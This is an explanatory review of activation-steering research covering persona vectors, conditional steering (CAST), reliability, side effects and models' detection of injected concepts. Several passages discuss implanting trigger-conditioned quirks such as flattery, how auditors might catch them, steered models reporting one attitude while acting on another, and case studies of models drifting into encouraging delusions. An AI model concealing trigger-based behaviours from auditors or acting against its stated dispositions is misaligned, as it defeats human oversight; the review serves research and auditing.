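A persona vector can also measure a trait without changing anything. Rescaled to length 1, the toy flattery vector is (0, 0.8, 0.6). Multiplying an answer's activations by the matching entries of this vector and adding the products gives the answer's score. The average plain answer scores 0.8 and the average flattering one scores 5.8. A new answer with activations (2, 3, 1) scores 3.0, a little under halfway between them.

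*The Assistant Axis* (2026) applies this to whole conversations, using a direction that represents a chat model's default assistant persona. In several case studies the model drifted away from that persona, and in some it encouraged delusions or social isolation. When the researchers replayed the same user messages while capping activations along that direction, the harmful behaviour decreased. The conversations were chosen as illustrations, so they don't show how often such drift occurs.

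Developers can use the same measurement to compare models before and after training. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026) fed the replies of several trained models to one unmodified chat model and measured its activations along seven persona vectors. Using the same model to process all the replies keeps the scores comparable. Models trained by reinforcement learning stayed within about 0.3 of their starting point on every trait, while training by imitation caused larger shifts.

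Measuring training text in advance could give an earlier warning. If the answers in a training set lie further along the flattery vector than the model's own answers to the same questions, training on them will probably make the model more flattering. *Where is the Mind?* (2026), which discusses what persona vectors imply about the identity of language models, reports that Chen and colleagues could predict and control personality shifts after narrow training in roughly this way. It also argues that if training adds a constant vector to the residual stream along a persona direction, training and steering are the same operation. This is true in that special case, but training changes many weights at once and its effects can depend on the text. This kind of monitoring also works only for traits that someone has built a vector for.

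### Which behaviours steer well

Bas and Novak compared 50 behaviours in five categories: persona archetypes such as pirates, personality traits, misaligned behaviours such as deception, style and format cues, and public figures such as Marie Curie. They built each vector from ten prompts and 20 questions, tried strengths from 1 to 20, and had GPT-4.1 score the answers for the trait, coherence and relevance to the question.

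As steering strength increased, the trait score rose to a peak at low to moderate strengths and then fell. Coherence and relevance fell from the start, so the answers were already worse at the strength where the trait score peaked. Both measures approached zero at the highest strengths. Across all trials, relevance averaged 44 out of 100 with steering and about 80 with a simple instruction to play the part, while coherence averaged 49 with steering and 88 with the instruction. The steering averages seem to include the highest strengths, in which case a well-chosen strength would score better.

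The trait scores varied widely by category:

| Category | Average trait score, steered | Average trait score, same model with an instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviours | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Persona archetypes | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Steering worked well for some style cues, such as double spacing, but for others, such as capital letters, it often did worse than an instruction. Bas and Novak conclude that steering can shift a model's disposition but can't supply the knowledge it needs to play Marie Curie convincingly.

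That conclusion goes further than the evidence. In the same paper's test of different strengths, archetypes and style cues reached higher trait scores than personality traits did, which seems inconsistent with the table. The paper also uses an instructed model as its comparison, not one without instructions or steering. Chat models are agreeable and conscientious by default, so some of the 90.8 may not come from steering. Golden Gate Claude, moreover, could give facts about the bridge, including the toll. The poor results for public figures could instead come from the vectors, the choice of layer 15 or the size of the model.

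The finding on misaligned behaviours has better support, because Zeng and colleagues found something similar in other models and compared the results with those from unsteered models. They tested 53 traits in Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. They called a trait natural if it scored at least 70 without steering and steering raised its score by at most 10 points, and steerable if it started below 70 and steering raised it by at least 10. In Qwen3-8B, 28 traits were steerable and 24 were natural. The largest gains were for exaggerated or undesirable styles, including hyperbole, rudeness and hallucination in Qwen3-8B, and hyperbole and flattery in gpt-oss-20b. All nine traits useful for tasks, such as resourcefulness, were natural in both models.

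Natural traits have little room to rise on a scale that stops at 100, so part of this contrast comes from the scale. *PERSONA* (2026) reports the same ceiling with three judges, but all three used a bounded scale. Zeng and colleagues also used gpt-oss-20b to judge its own answers, and did not test whether random vectors of the same length have similar effects.

Bas and Novak found that the separation between the positive and negative examples did not predict how well steering worked across the 50 behaviours (the correlation was −0.045). The number of examples seemed to matter more. About 10 were enough to find the direction, while 100 or more allowed higher strengths before the text became incoherent. Simple statistics would predict this if the accidental differences between examples are independent. Ten times as many examples would then shrink the average of those differences by a factor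 of about three, so the researcher could steer about three times as strongly with the same amount of unintended effect. But the paper shows how results change with the number of examples for only one behaviour, the vegan persona.

Standard benchmarks can miss the loss of coherence. Izawa and colleagues steered Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B towards six traits and found that coherence collapsed sooner when they amplified a trait than when they suppressed one. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, changed by less than 0.5% for five of the six traits, even at strengths where the text no longer made sense. The researchers then steered only three attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention layer, instead of the whole residual stream. In Qwen, with coherence held at 80 or above, this raised the average achievable humour score from 18 to 61, so at least some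 of the usual loss of quality comes from where researchers add the vector.

Combining traits is less predictable. Zeng and colleagues added two vectors at once for all 171 pairs of 19 general traits in Qwen3-8B. Both traits remained strong in 64 pairs, one suppressed the other in 67, and both weakened in 40. In all 40 of those pairs, both traits were steerable, although 80 other steerable pairs did not have this problem. Both traits never weakened in a pair containing a natural trait, possibly because the model shows natural traits with little help from a vector.

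### Formats and required words

A verbal tic is narrower than a trait: the model keeps using one word or ends every answer in the same way. The closest work on contrast vectors is by Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models Through Activation Steering*. They paired each request with a copy that also contained an instruction, such as "List some facts about Lionel Messi" with and without a demand for JSON, a data format. Subtracting the activations at the last token and averaging over many requests left a vector for the instruction itself. They rescaled it to length 1, which gives a direction u, and for formats they set the strength separately at each token:

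α = z − u · h

Here z is the average amount of the direction in prompts that contain the instruction, and u · h is the amount already present. The method is a form of clamping that uses a contrast vector instead of an SAE feature.

Without written instructions, the four models tested met format requirements about 10% of the time by accident, and steering raised this to about 30%. Responses shortened smoothly as the strength of a brevity vector increased, with one film plot shrinking from 324 words at strength 0 to 23 at strength 40. Steering worked poorly for a requirement to end with a particular sentence, because the sentence differed between examples and averaging blurred it. Steering might still produce a tic, since a tic would use the same sentence every time.

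To make a model use a particular word, Stolfo and colleagues built a vector for that word from only 20 examples. The word then appeared more often in the answers of both models they tested, though they do not mark these increases as statistically significant. Vectors built from instructions to avoid a word also made it more likely, presumably because such an instruction still causes the activations to represent the word. Subtracting the vector for including the word was much better at suppressing it, and most of those reductions were significant.

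This is only indirect evidence that steering can produce a tic. Each test paired a request with a keyword and checked whether the answer contained it, but a tic would have to appear in answers to requests that didn't come with the keyword. Steering also lowered the quality of answers about as much as adding the instruction in words did, and it occasionally produced nonsense.

### Whether these habits are quirks

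The user did not ask for any of these habits, but they count as quirks only if they persist, and few of the experiments test for persistence. Zeng and colleagues used single questions designed to give the model a chance to show each trait. For evil, one question was what to do with a neighbour's lost wallet full of cash. The answers show how the model behaves when it has such a chance, but not whether the trait would appear in an answer about tax or last through a long conversation.

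A program can check whether a response is in lower case or contains a required word, but detecting flattery requires a judge, because "great question" may just be polite and a response can praise a bad business plan in sober language. In these studies, the judge is nearly always another model. Bas and Novak warn that their judge may have favoured obvious caricatures of a trait over subtle, realistic expressions of it. Under the judge prompt in *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026), a completely incorrect answer can still score 100 for coherence.

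An average trait score can also hide how often a habit appears. The transferred evil vector gave gpt-oss-20b an average score of 61.6, with a spread of 44.4. If the spread is a standard deviation across answers, it is close to 48.6, the largest possible for that average on a scale of 0 to 100. Most answers must then have scored near 0 or near 100, so the model was sometimes thoroughly evil and sometimes not evil at all. The share of answers above a chosen score would describe this behaviour better than the average.

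### Habits that depend on the situation

Many quirks appear only in certain situations. A model might flatter users who share their own writing but answer bluntly about code, or recommend one brand only when someone asks about shoes. Adding a vector at every token can sometimes produce this kind of quirk, since a model steered towards flattery can flatter only when there is something to praise. But the person steering can't control which situations trigger the behaviour, and the vector affects every other answer too.

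Conditional activation steering, or CAST, adds a switch. Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, build one contrast vector for the behaviour and another for the situation, the condition vector. While the model processes a prompt, the program measures how closely the activations line up with the condition vector. The update is

h′ = h + gαv

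where g is 1 if the similarity is on the chosen side of a threshold and 0 otherwise. An automatic search picks the layer and threshold that best separate examples of the situation from other prompts. Once the switch is on, the program adds the behaviour vector at every later step of the answer.

Lee and colleagues tested this with refusals. In the small Qwen 1.5 model, refusals of harmful requests rose from 45.8% to 90.7%, while refusals of harmless ones rose only from 0% to 2.2%. Ordinary steering made the models refuse both kinds of request. Lee and colleagues also built separate conditions for subjects such as hate speech and legal opinions, joined them with "or", and reversed the threshold so that a model refused everything outside one subject. The reversed rule worked better for hate speech than for legal opinions, which are closer in meaning to the other subjects.

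Replacing the refusal vector with a flattery vector, and the condition with "the user is sharing their own writing", would produce a conditional quirk. Lee and colleagues expect other behaviours to work the same way, but they tested only refusal. Refusal is easy to switch on or off because the first few words of an answer usually determine whether the model refuses. A quirk of manner is harder because it has to last through the whole answer without ruining the text.

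Later methods make the switch finer, but mainly for suppressing concepts. *GAPS* (Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues, 2026) builds on either CAST or DSAS, which varies the steering strength gradually instead of switching it on and off. It steers only the entries of the residual stream that reliably carry the unwanted concept and currently appear to be expressing it. In Gemma-3 4B, DSAS alone reduced toxic continuations from 6.52% to 3.52%, and adding this selection reduced them to 0.48%. When the aim was to remove everyday concepts such as "balloon" from the same model's output, CAST left 65% of the original score and CAST with this selection left 49%.

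These conditional methods can't simply be reversed to produce a fixation. A method for suppressing talk of balloons can act when balloons are mentioned, but a fixation has to bring them up where nothing suggests them, so it needs another trigger. The same difficulty affects SADI, another conditional method, which *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) describes as amplifying selected activations in proportion to their existing strength. If a topic is absent from the conversation, there is little to amplify.

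In principle, CAST can therefore produce quirks tied to a recognisable subject or kind of request. It has no obvious way to produce a habit that appears at random in one answer in a thousand, or one that depends on something several turns earlier, unless the activations carry that information clearly. Quirks implanted by training can have more complicated triggers. CAST also sometimes triggers the behaviour on the wrong prompts, which an auditor could exploit. At the 2.2% rate that Lee and colleagues measured on harmless prompts, a tester who sent 100 ordinary requests would have about an 89% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once without knowing its intended trigger.

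## How reliable steering is

Louapre's best setting gave a good answer about the Eiffel Tower less than half the time, whereas Bas and Novak's vectors for personality traits averaged about 91 out of 100. These results are hard to compare, partly because people mean different things when they call steering reliable. They may mean that a vector works on most prompts, that a method works for most concepts, that a method works in most models, or that a vector changes only the intended behaviour. Success in one of these senses is weak evidence of success in the others.

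### From one prompt to the next

Early papers on contrast vectors mostly reported an average effect over many prompts. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, measured the effect on each prompt. They used 40 sets of multiple-choice questions, each about one behaviour or attitude, and built a vector for each set in two chat models, Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B. For each question, they added the vector at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and recorded how strongly the model preferred the answer that shows the behaviour. They measured this preference as the difference between the raw scores (logits) of the two answer tokens. The  slope of a line fitted to the seven results is the question's steerability.

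For every behaviour, the slopes varied widely between questions, and some were negative, meaning the vector pushed the model towards the opposite answer. In several sets this happened on almost half of the questions. An average can hide this. If half the questions have a slope of 3 and the other half −1, the average is 1 and the vector appears to work.

The answer format explains some of this variation. Tan and colleagues had randomised which letter stood for the behaviour, so the vector should not have contained the difference between A and B. Even so, some behaviours were easier to steer when the matching answer was A and others when it was B, and "Yes" and "No" had a similar effect. Balancing the examples was therefore not enough to remove this bias. The format accounted for much of the variation between questions in some sets, but in others most of it remained unexplained.

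*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* tests two ways to spot a bad vector before using it, both based on the activations the vector is computed from. The first is the average cosine similarity between the vector and the difference within each pair of examples. In the toy flattery example, the differences were (0, 2, 3) and (0, 6, 3) and the vector was (0, 4, 3), so the average similarity is 0.96. The second is the separation between the positive and negative examples. Steering tended to be less reliable when either measure was lower. But Bas and Novak found that separation had no predictive value across their 50 behaviours, so separation isn't yet a dependable check.

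Fixation vectors are harder to make reliable than most, because they must work on requests unlike the examples used to build them. When Tan and colleagues changed the system prompt or the user's message, vectors that had worked before usually still worked, but less well on average, particularly in Qwen. They carried over best when the unsteered model behaved similarly under both prompts. This is a problem because steering is usually meant to make a model do something it does not normally do. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) reports that vectors built on prompts designed to bring out a style worked significantly less well when used on summaries and emails.

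### From one concept to the next

AxBench, which Wu and colleagues released in January 2025, tests steering methods on 500 concepts. Earlier benchmarks covered only a few methods on very small problems. The concepts come from the labels of SAE features in two of Google's Gemma 2 models, with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters. Each method had to work a concept into the answers to ordinary instructions, and a language model scored the answers on the scale that Louapre adopted.

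The methods included SAE features, contrast vectors, several kinds of fine-tuning, and prompting, in which another model writes an instruction to include the concept. Across the two models, prompting averaged about 0.89 out of 2, LoRA (a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of extra weights) about 0.62, contrast vectors about 0.24 and SAE features about 0.17. A passing answer scores at least 1, so at most about 17% of the SAE answers can have passed.

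Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that this result underestimates SAEs. AxBench had chosen features using labels written by language models. Jørgensen and Hansen instead used posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites whose users tag each post with its topics. For a tag such as "baseball", they looked for a feature that was active on posts with the tag and inactive on the rest. They discarded features with little estimated influence on the model's output and kept the 50 best remaining pairs of feature and tag. They tried 20 strengths for each feature, with 20 answers at each, and chose each feature's strength separately. By their account, AxBench had used one strength for all features.

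With these changes, SAE steering came close to AxBench's score for LoRA but remained below prompting. The improvement applies only to concepts for which the SAE has a good feature. Someone who starts with a concept may not find a good feature for it, as Templeton and colleagues discovered with the London boroughs.

So prompting still works best, followed by LoRA and carefully chosen SAE features, which perform similarly. *Mind the Coherence Gap*, a post on the Alignment Forum, reports a similar advantage for prompting in two Llama models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. It compares plain instructions with Auto Steer, a tool from the company Goodfire that selects features automatically, on ten goals with 30 prompts each. Auto Steer reduced coherence by about 0.6 points and still produced less of the target behaviour than plain instructions did. Using both together changed behaviour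 the most but also reduced coherence somewhat.

Jørgensen and Hansen remark that comparing steering with prompting can seem unfair, since developers train chat models to follow instructions. The comparison is fair if the goal is just to produce the behaviour, but a poor score against prompting is irrelevant to whether a model represents a concept at all.

Changing how researchers extract the vector made a larger difference. In *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025; published in *Science* in February 2026), Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan and colleagues steered models towards 512 concepts in five classes: fears, love of a particular place, personas, expertise in a subject, and moods. To build a vector for a fear of marriage, for example, they compared activations on general statements such as "Life is what you make of it", with and without an opening instruction to play someone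 afraid of marriage. They read the activations at one token near the end of the prompt.

Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026), in *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, found that the choice of token mattered enormously. Every Llama prompt ends with the same four tokens, which open the assistant's turn: a marker that starts a header, the word "assistant", a marker that closes the header, and a line break. All four come after the whole request, so they might seem interchangeable. For Llama 3.1 8B, the shares of concepts that the method steered successfully were as follows:

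| Class | Closing marker, the original choice | Best of the four tokens | Token chosen at each layer by attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fears | 10.3% | 74.5% | 72.7% |
| Love of a place | 20.0% | 76.7% | 77.9% |
| Personas | 62.5% | 62.5% | 62.7% |
| Expertise | 54.7% | 54.7% | 78.6% |
| Moods | 99.0% | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| Average | 49.3% | 73.5% | 78.2% |

The last column uses an automatic rule that picks, at each layer, whichever of the four tokens attends most to the opening instruction, on the assumption that this token carries most of the concept. An instruction to fear snakes affects the answer to "What is your greatest fear?" much more than the answer to "What color is the sky?", yet the original method labelled both prompts as equally fearful. Davarmanesh and colleagues replaced the labels of 0 and 1 with the measured amount of attention, which raised the success rate above 90%. The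 full method reached about 95%.

The success rate for love of a place, the class closest to Golden Gate Claude, rose from 20% to almost 78% without any change to the model or the concepts. A finding that a concept "can't be steered" therefore depends on the method as well as the concept. Tan and colleagues also found behaviours they could not steer, and suggested small or poor data as one possible explanation.

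*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) makes the stronger claim that no method can work at a point where the residual stream does not yet represent the concept. It proposes a score that is high when the concept's representation lines up with the model's output. In five models, across 24 families of simple two-way concepts, the correlation between this score and the largest steering effect was 0.86 to 0.91. The score would be a useful screening test, but it may not work for fixations, since Louapre's feature worked even though the tokens it promoted most directly had nothing to do with the Eiffel Tower.

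Steering also works better for some habits than others. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* covers 36 vectors. Steering worked best for traits that shape a whole text, such as its structure and general style, and worst for unusual styles and habits that show only in particular places. This suggests that a verbal tic would be hard to produce. Steering strengths also don't transfer between concepts. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes a model that learned a direction for each concept during training and uses those directions to make its predictions. Even in that model, the same strength shifts the output more for some concepts than for others.

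### From one model to the next

Beaglehole and colleagues tested hundreds of concepts and concluded that newer, larger models are more steerable. If so, most published experiments, which use small open models, would understate what steering can do in commercial ones.

Later work by Davarmanesh and colleagues, which shares Radhakrishnan as an author with the earlier paper, makes the conclusion less secure. An 8-billion-parameter model that had looked less than half steerable was about 95% steerable with better extraction. Any comparison that applies one recipe to models of different sizes therefore also measures how well the recipe suits each model. If a small model can reach 95%, a larger one has little room to do better on the same test.

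They also found that the best layers to steer were different in larger models. The most useful layers were generally in the middle of Llama 3.1 8B, but tended to be nearer the front in Llama 3.3 70B and nearer the back in the larger Qwen models. For Llama 70B, steering about half the layers worked roughly as well as the best setting, which steered around 70 layers. A team that followed the usual advice to steer in the middle could wrongly conclude that a large model is hard to steer.

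Tan and colleagues found that steerability varied less between models than between behaviours. The same sets of questions tended to be steerable in both Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B. But these models come from different families and are similar in size, so comparing them can't show whether scale affects steerability. Larger models may well be more steerable, but testing this would require tuning the extraction and the choice of layers separately for each model, on a test hard enough that small models don't score near the maximum.

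### Side effects

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024), published five months after Golden Gate Claude, was the first detailed look at steering's side effects in a commercial model. It covers 29 features of Claude 3 Sonnet, all related to social bias or political ideology. The researchers steered each feature at strengths between −20 and 20 and gave the model multiple-choice tests of knowledge, bias and political opinion. General abilities held up between −5 and 5, a "sweet spot" that was the same for all 29 features.

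Inside the sweet spot, steering the features still had unintended effects. Raising a feature labelled "gender bias awareness" from −5 to 5 increased the model's gender bias score by 10% and its age bias score by 13%. A feature for opposition to abortion increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while a feature about immigration changed them by only 3.9%. Anthropic had labelled the features by the texts that activate them, not by their effects.

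Steering two features, one for neutrality and one for multiple perspectives, had the useful side effect of lowering bias scores in all nine categories of one test, though the neutrality feature may have slightly reduced accuracy. In a small comparison, ordinary instructions had side effects similar to those of steering. The implementation may have worsened the side effects of steering, because it steered the model during both the question and the answer. Steering only during the answer might have been more precise, but Anthropic did not test this.

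These results are two years old and come from a single model, but later work has found similar problems elsewhere. *SteeringSafety* (2025) tests five steering methods on Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B and measures how each affects behaviours other than its target. Success depended on the combination of method, model and behaviour, and poor combinations badly disrupted other behaviours. So finding no side effects from one vector in one model is weak evidence that the method has none in general.

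Adding more vectors makes the trade-off worse. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* tests combining up to four at once, using several methods. With each added vector, the traits became weaker and the text less coherent, and none of the methods prevented this.

### One direction, several effects

Most of the methods so far treat the steering vector as the concept and the strength as its amount. John Hewitt of Columbia University challenges both assumptions in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026). He argues against the hypothesis as defined by Chris Olah of Anthropic. Under that definition, a stronger presence of a feature should correspond to more of the same direction, and the presence of two features should correspond to the sum of their directions.

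Hewitt learned his vectors by gradient descent instead of computing them from averages. Gradient descent adjusts the entries of a vector step by step until it makes the desired answers more likely, and he added a penalty for changing the model's predictions too much. In his first experiment, he learned a single direction that steers for four tasks, one of which was writing responses with a negative tone. At each of four strengths, it steers for a different task and not for the other three. In the second experiment, he learned two vectors that steer for different tasks, and their sum steers for an unrelated third task.

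A simple example shows how this is possible in a network that uses ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. Let x be the amount of some direction in the residual stream, and suppose a later layer computes

ReLU(x − 1) − 2 ReLU(x − 2) + ReLU(x − 3)

This combination is zero when x is 1 or less, rises to 1 at x = 2 and returns to zero from x = 3 onwards. The layer could contain a second combination of the same shape that peaks at x = 5. The same vector would then trigger one behaviour at a strength of 2 and another at 5. Adding two vectors can also produce an effect that neither produces alone. If one vector supplies x = 1 and another supplies y = 1, then ReLU(x + y − 1) is zero for either vector alone and 1 for both together. Real models are far more complicated, and Hewitt's vectors may work in some other way.

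Hewitt's experiments refute the claims that every direction represents one concept at every strength and that adding two working vectors must combine their effects. He used gradient descent to search for vectors that violate these claims, so the results don't show how often vectors made in the usual way would do the same. Hewitt says that some directions may be truly linear. He distinguishes a strong version of the linear representation hypothesis, in which all features are directions, from a weak version, in which only some are. His results are consistent with the weak version.

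Hewitt sees no reason to think that vectors built by optimisation are unnatural, or that contrast vectors and SAE features better reflect what the model uses. He argues that an average of activations is also an odd object in a space with thousands of dimensions, and that learned vectors steer better while preserving the quality of the text. He invites anyone who disagrees to define "natural" in a way that excludes his examples.

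How well a vector steers doesn't settle this, because a vector can be effective without matching anything the model normally computes. Ordinary vectors have also produced milder effects than Hewitt's examples. As the strength rose, Louapre's model went from the tower to gibberish with no coherent second subject in between, and the model steered towards "problem" drifted only between related meanings. It is sensible to test a vector at the strength and in the combination in which someone will use it, because a good result at a strength of 5 does not guarantee a weaker version of the same behaviour at 2.

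### What the tests can miss

Tan and colleagues and Anthropic both relied on multiple-choice questions, which are easy to score but poor at detecting damage to free text, as Izawa and colleagues' results on MMLU showed. Anthropic used MMLU to find its "sweet spot", the range of steering strengths at which the model could still pick correct answers. The model's prose may already have deteriorated within that range.

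A multiple-choice answer is often a single token, whereas a written answer can be hundreds of tokens long, with each token depending on those before it. If steering had a 0.5% chance of derailing the text at each token, a one-token answer would stay on track 99.5% of the time, but a 512-token answer, the limit in Louapre's main comparison, would do so only about 8% of the time. Anthropic lists its dependence on multiple-choice tests as a limitation and suggests having people compare the steered model's responses instead.

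Another shortcut is to ask the steered model about itself. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) tested whether a vector that changes a model's self-reported willingness to take risks also changes the risks it takes. They steered four open chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They measured behaviour with two psychology tasks, in which the player turns over cards or pumps up a balloon for a growing reward and can lose by going too far. They measured self-report with a general personality questionnaire and one about willingness to take risks.

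The researchers built vectors in nine ways. They also added random vectors of matching size, a control that many steering studies lack, and counted an effect only if it was more than 3.5 standard deviations from the average effect of the random vectors. Each count below is out of all combinations of method, model and test:

| Source of the vector | Clear effect on choices | Clear effect on self-report |
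|---|---|---|
| Descriptions of a risk-taking or Big Five personality | 0 of 40 | 31 of 40 |
| The model's own choices in the task | 16 of 16 | Weak and inconsistent |
| Instructions to take or avoid risks in the task | 11 of 16 | 24 of 32 |

A model steered with a description of a thrill-seeker would describe itself as one but go on playing as before. Steering at up to eight times the main strength did not change this. Vectors built from the model's own choices changed how it played but had little effect on what it said.

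Vectors from instructions seem to be the exception, but Kocielnik and colleagues traced most of these vectors' effect on behaviour to shortcuts, such as a preference for larger quantities. When they removed those components, only 32% of the effect remained. The vectors from the model's own choices kept only 7% of their effect on the other task, so they may represent something closer to "turn over more cards" than to boldness. None of the nine methods clearly found a general disposition to take risks that governs both what the model says and what it does.

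The researchers could also control the model's choices and self-report separately. They added a vector for each, then reversed the sign of one. In 69% to 89% of these reversed combinations, depending on the model, the model reported one attitude to risk and acted on the opposite one. The study covers only risk-taking, and the researchers measured choices from the probabilities of answer tokens in simple games, so the split could be smaller in longer, more realistic tasks.

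Unsteered models also show a gap between self-report and behaviour. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compares what such models report about themselves with how people rate their behaviour. For guardedness, a trait on which the human raters agreed fairly well, the correlation was −0.14. The correlation was highest for verbosity, at 0.40, but a model's self-reported verbosity still did not predict how many words it wrote.

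Asking a steered model "Who are you?" is a poor test of fixation on its own. Louapre's model could describe itself as a metal structure and still produce ordinary business ideas. Anthropic's most quoted example, "I am the Golden Gate Bridge", is also only a self-report.

### Over many turns

AxBench, Tan and colleagues, and Louapre all scored answers to single requests, so their results don't show whether a steered topic would return over a long conversation. It probably would, since the steering continues and earlier mentions of the topic stay in the text. Damage could build up in the same way, since the model's repetitive sentences stay in the text too. *The Assistant Axis* did study conversations with many turns, but it used steering to hold the model close to its normal persona.

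Tan and colleagues built steering vectors on ordinary questions, then applied them to changed prompts. In one change, the user's message asked for less of the behaviour, which is the nearest thing to a request to stop. In another, the system prompt asked for more of the behaviour and the user asked for less. Across these changes taken together, the vectors kept much of their effect, although it was usually weaker than on the original prompts.

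This does not mean that the vector overrode the user, because steerability is a slope. It measures how far the vector moves the model's preference, not where the preference ends up. Suppose a model is undecided between two answers, and the user's request lowers its preference for the steered answer from 0 to −4. A vector with a slope of 2, added at a strength of 1.5, raises the preference by 3, as it would without the request. The preference is then −1, so the model gives the steered answer only about 27% of the time.

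A multiple-choice question also can't show whether a model complies at first and relapses two paragraphs later, or starts on the steered topic and then abandons it. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (McKenzie, Pepper and Servaes, 2026) reports the second behaviour in Llama 3.3 70B. To test persistence properly, researchers would steer a chat model throughout a conversation of perhaps 20 unrelated requests, ask it halfway through to drop the topic, and count mentions of the topic before and after. They would need to repeat the conversation with an unsteered model, and again with a system prompt ordering the model to mention the topic, to show whether asking the model to stop is less effective against steering than against an instruction.

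## Whether a steered model notices and recovers

Louapre's Llama sometimes claimed to be the Eiffel Tower and then took it back, and the larger Llama 3.3 70B sometimes abandons the steered topic partway through an answer. These answers look as if the model noticed the steering and fought it off. But noticing and recovering are separate abilities, and a model can have one without the other. Researchers have tested three:

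- detection, which means reporting that someone has added something to the activations,
- identification, which means naming the concept that the added vector stands for,
- resistance, which means staying on task while the steering continues.

A model can detect steering in two ways. It can infer from its own text that something is wrong, as any reader could after finding three sentences about a bridge in an answer about tax. The altered activations can also directly affect what it reports about being steered, before it has written anything odd. Only the second way could reveal steering that doesn't show in the output, so experiments on detection try to rule out the first.

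### Injected concepts in Claude

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2025) introduced the standard test and applied it to several of Anthropic's Claude models. Lindsey computed a vector for each of 50 random words by recording the activations at the end of the request "Tell me about" that word and subtracting the average for other words. He then told the model that researchers could inject "thoughts" into its activations, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. On some trials he added a word's vector to the activations, starting just before this question and continuing until the end of the answer. To succeed, the model had to report an injected thought before mentioning the concept, and then name the concept correctly.

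The best models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, succeeded on about 20% of trials at the most favourable injection strength and layer (about two-thirds of the way through the network). The production models reported an injected thought in none of 100 trials without injection.

Lindsey tested several more mundane explanations for the model's reports. The vectors didn't make the model say yes more often to unrelated questions whose answer was no, which suggests they weren't just making it say yes to everything. To check whether the model said yes only because that let it talk about the concept, Lindsey invited it to discuss a concept of its choice if it detected nothing. It still detected the injection in 18% of 50 trials. The size of the change wasn't enough to explain the results either. Random vectors had no effect until they were as long as a concept vector at strength 8, four times the usual strength,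 and even then the model reported only 9 out of 100.

The result depends heavily on explaining the set-up to the model first. When Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", Opus 4.1 answered yes in 20% of trials without injection and 42% with it, but just 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had detected the injected concept.

Another of Lindsey's experiments tested how a model judges text it has already produced. He forced the model's reply to be an unrelated word, such as "bread", and then asked whether it had meant to say that. Opus 4.1 usually called it an accident. When he added the vector for "bread" to the activations before the forced word, the model more often accepted the word as intended and made up a reason for it. Adding the vector after the word did not have this effect. The model's judgement therefore depended on its earlier activations as well as the text.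 This could make it harder for a steered model to notice its fixation, because steering also adds the concept before the model writes about it.

### What the model detects

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Macar, Yang and colleagues repeated the test on open models to find out how detection works. Lindsey advised the project, so it is not a fully independent replication. In Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3-235B, three versions of the prompt produced no false positives, including one that told the model injections were rarer than they were. Two other versions, one that hinted at what an injection would feel like and one that didn't mention injections, produced more false positives and fewer detections. The paper's summary reports 0% false positives "across diverse prompts", but this isn't true of those two.

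False positives also depend on the model's training. Before chat training, Gemma reported an injected thought in 42.3% of trials without one and in about 40% of trials with one, so its answers did not help distinguish the two. Published copies of OLMo 3.1 32B from each stage of training show where false positives fell. They stayed high after the model learned to imitate example answers, then dropped to almost zero after the next stage, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers.

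Macar and colleagues traced detection in Gemma to a two-stage process. By default, certain features in later layers, which they call gates, push the answer towards "No". An injected vector activates many weaker features in the layers just after the injection, which together suppress the gates and make a "Yes" possible. When the researchers set the gates back to their values from a run without injection, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. Copying the gates' values from a steered run into an unsteered one produced false reports in up to 25.1% of trials. The gates are therefore an important but incomplete part of the mechanism. Naming the concept depends mostly on other, later layers.

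Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, argue that detecting an injection gives a model almost no information about which concept was injected. They injected 821 concepts into Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At the best layer, Qwen reported an injection in 53.9% of usable answers, but it named the right concept in no more than 13.9% at any layer. Of its 4,733 wrong guesses, 74.8% were "apple", which was also Llama's most common wrong guess. The models' wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete and pleasant words, whereas partial access to the concept should have produced guesses related to it.

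Three further experiments separate detection from identification:

- When Lederman and Mahowald put the concept word into the model's previous reply, correct naming in Qwen rose by up to 17.7 percentage points and detection by at most 11.4.
- When they stopped steering at the end of the prompt, Qwen detected injections about as often as before but mentioned the concept much less, particularly for injections in later layers.
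- Qwen's wrong guesses came about 12 words into the answer, while correct ones took between 15 and 43 words on average, depending on the layer.

Lederman and Mahowald conclude that when a steered model correctly names the concept, this is mostly because steering makes it likely to mention the concept sooner or later.

Both groups find that detection and identification use different mechanisms. They seem to disagree about whether the concept matters to detection, but both findings can be true, because a detector can be more sensitive to some concepts than to others and still pass on only a yes or a no. In Gemma, Macar and colleagues found that detection rates ranged from 0% for "monuments" to 97% for "trees", and that some of the weaker features were specific to a subject, such as geological terms for "granite".

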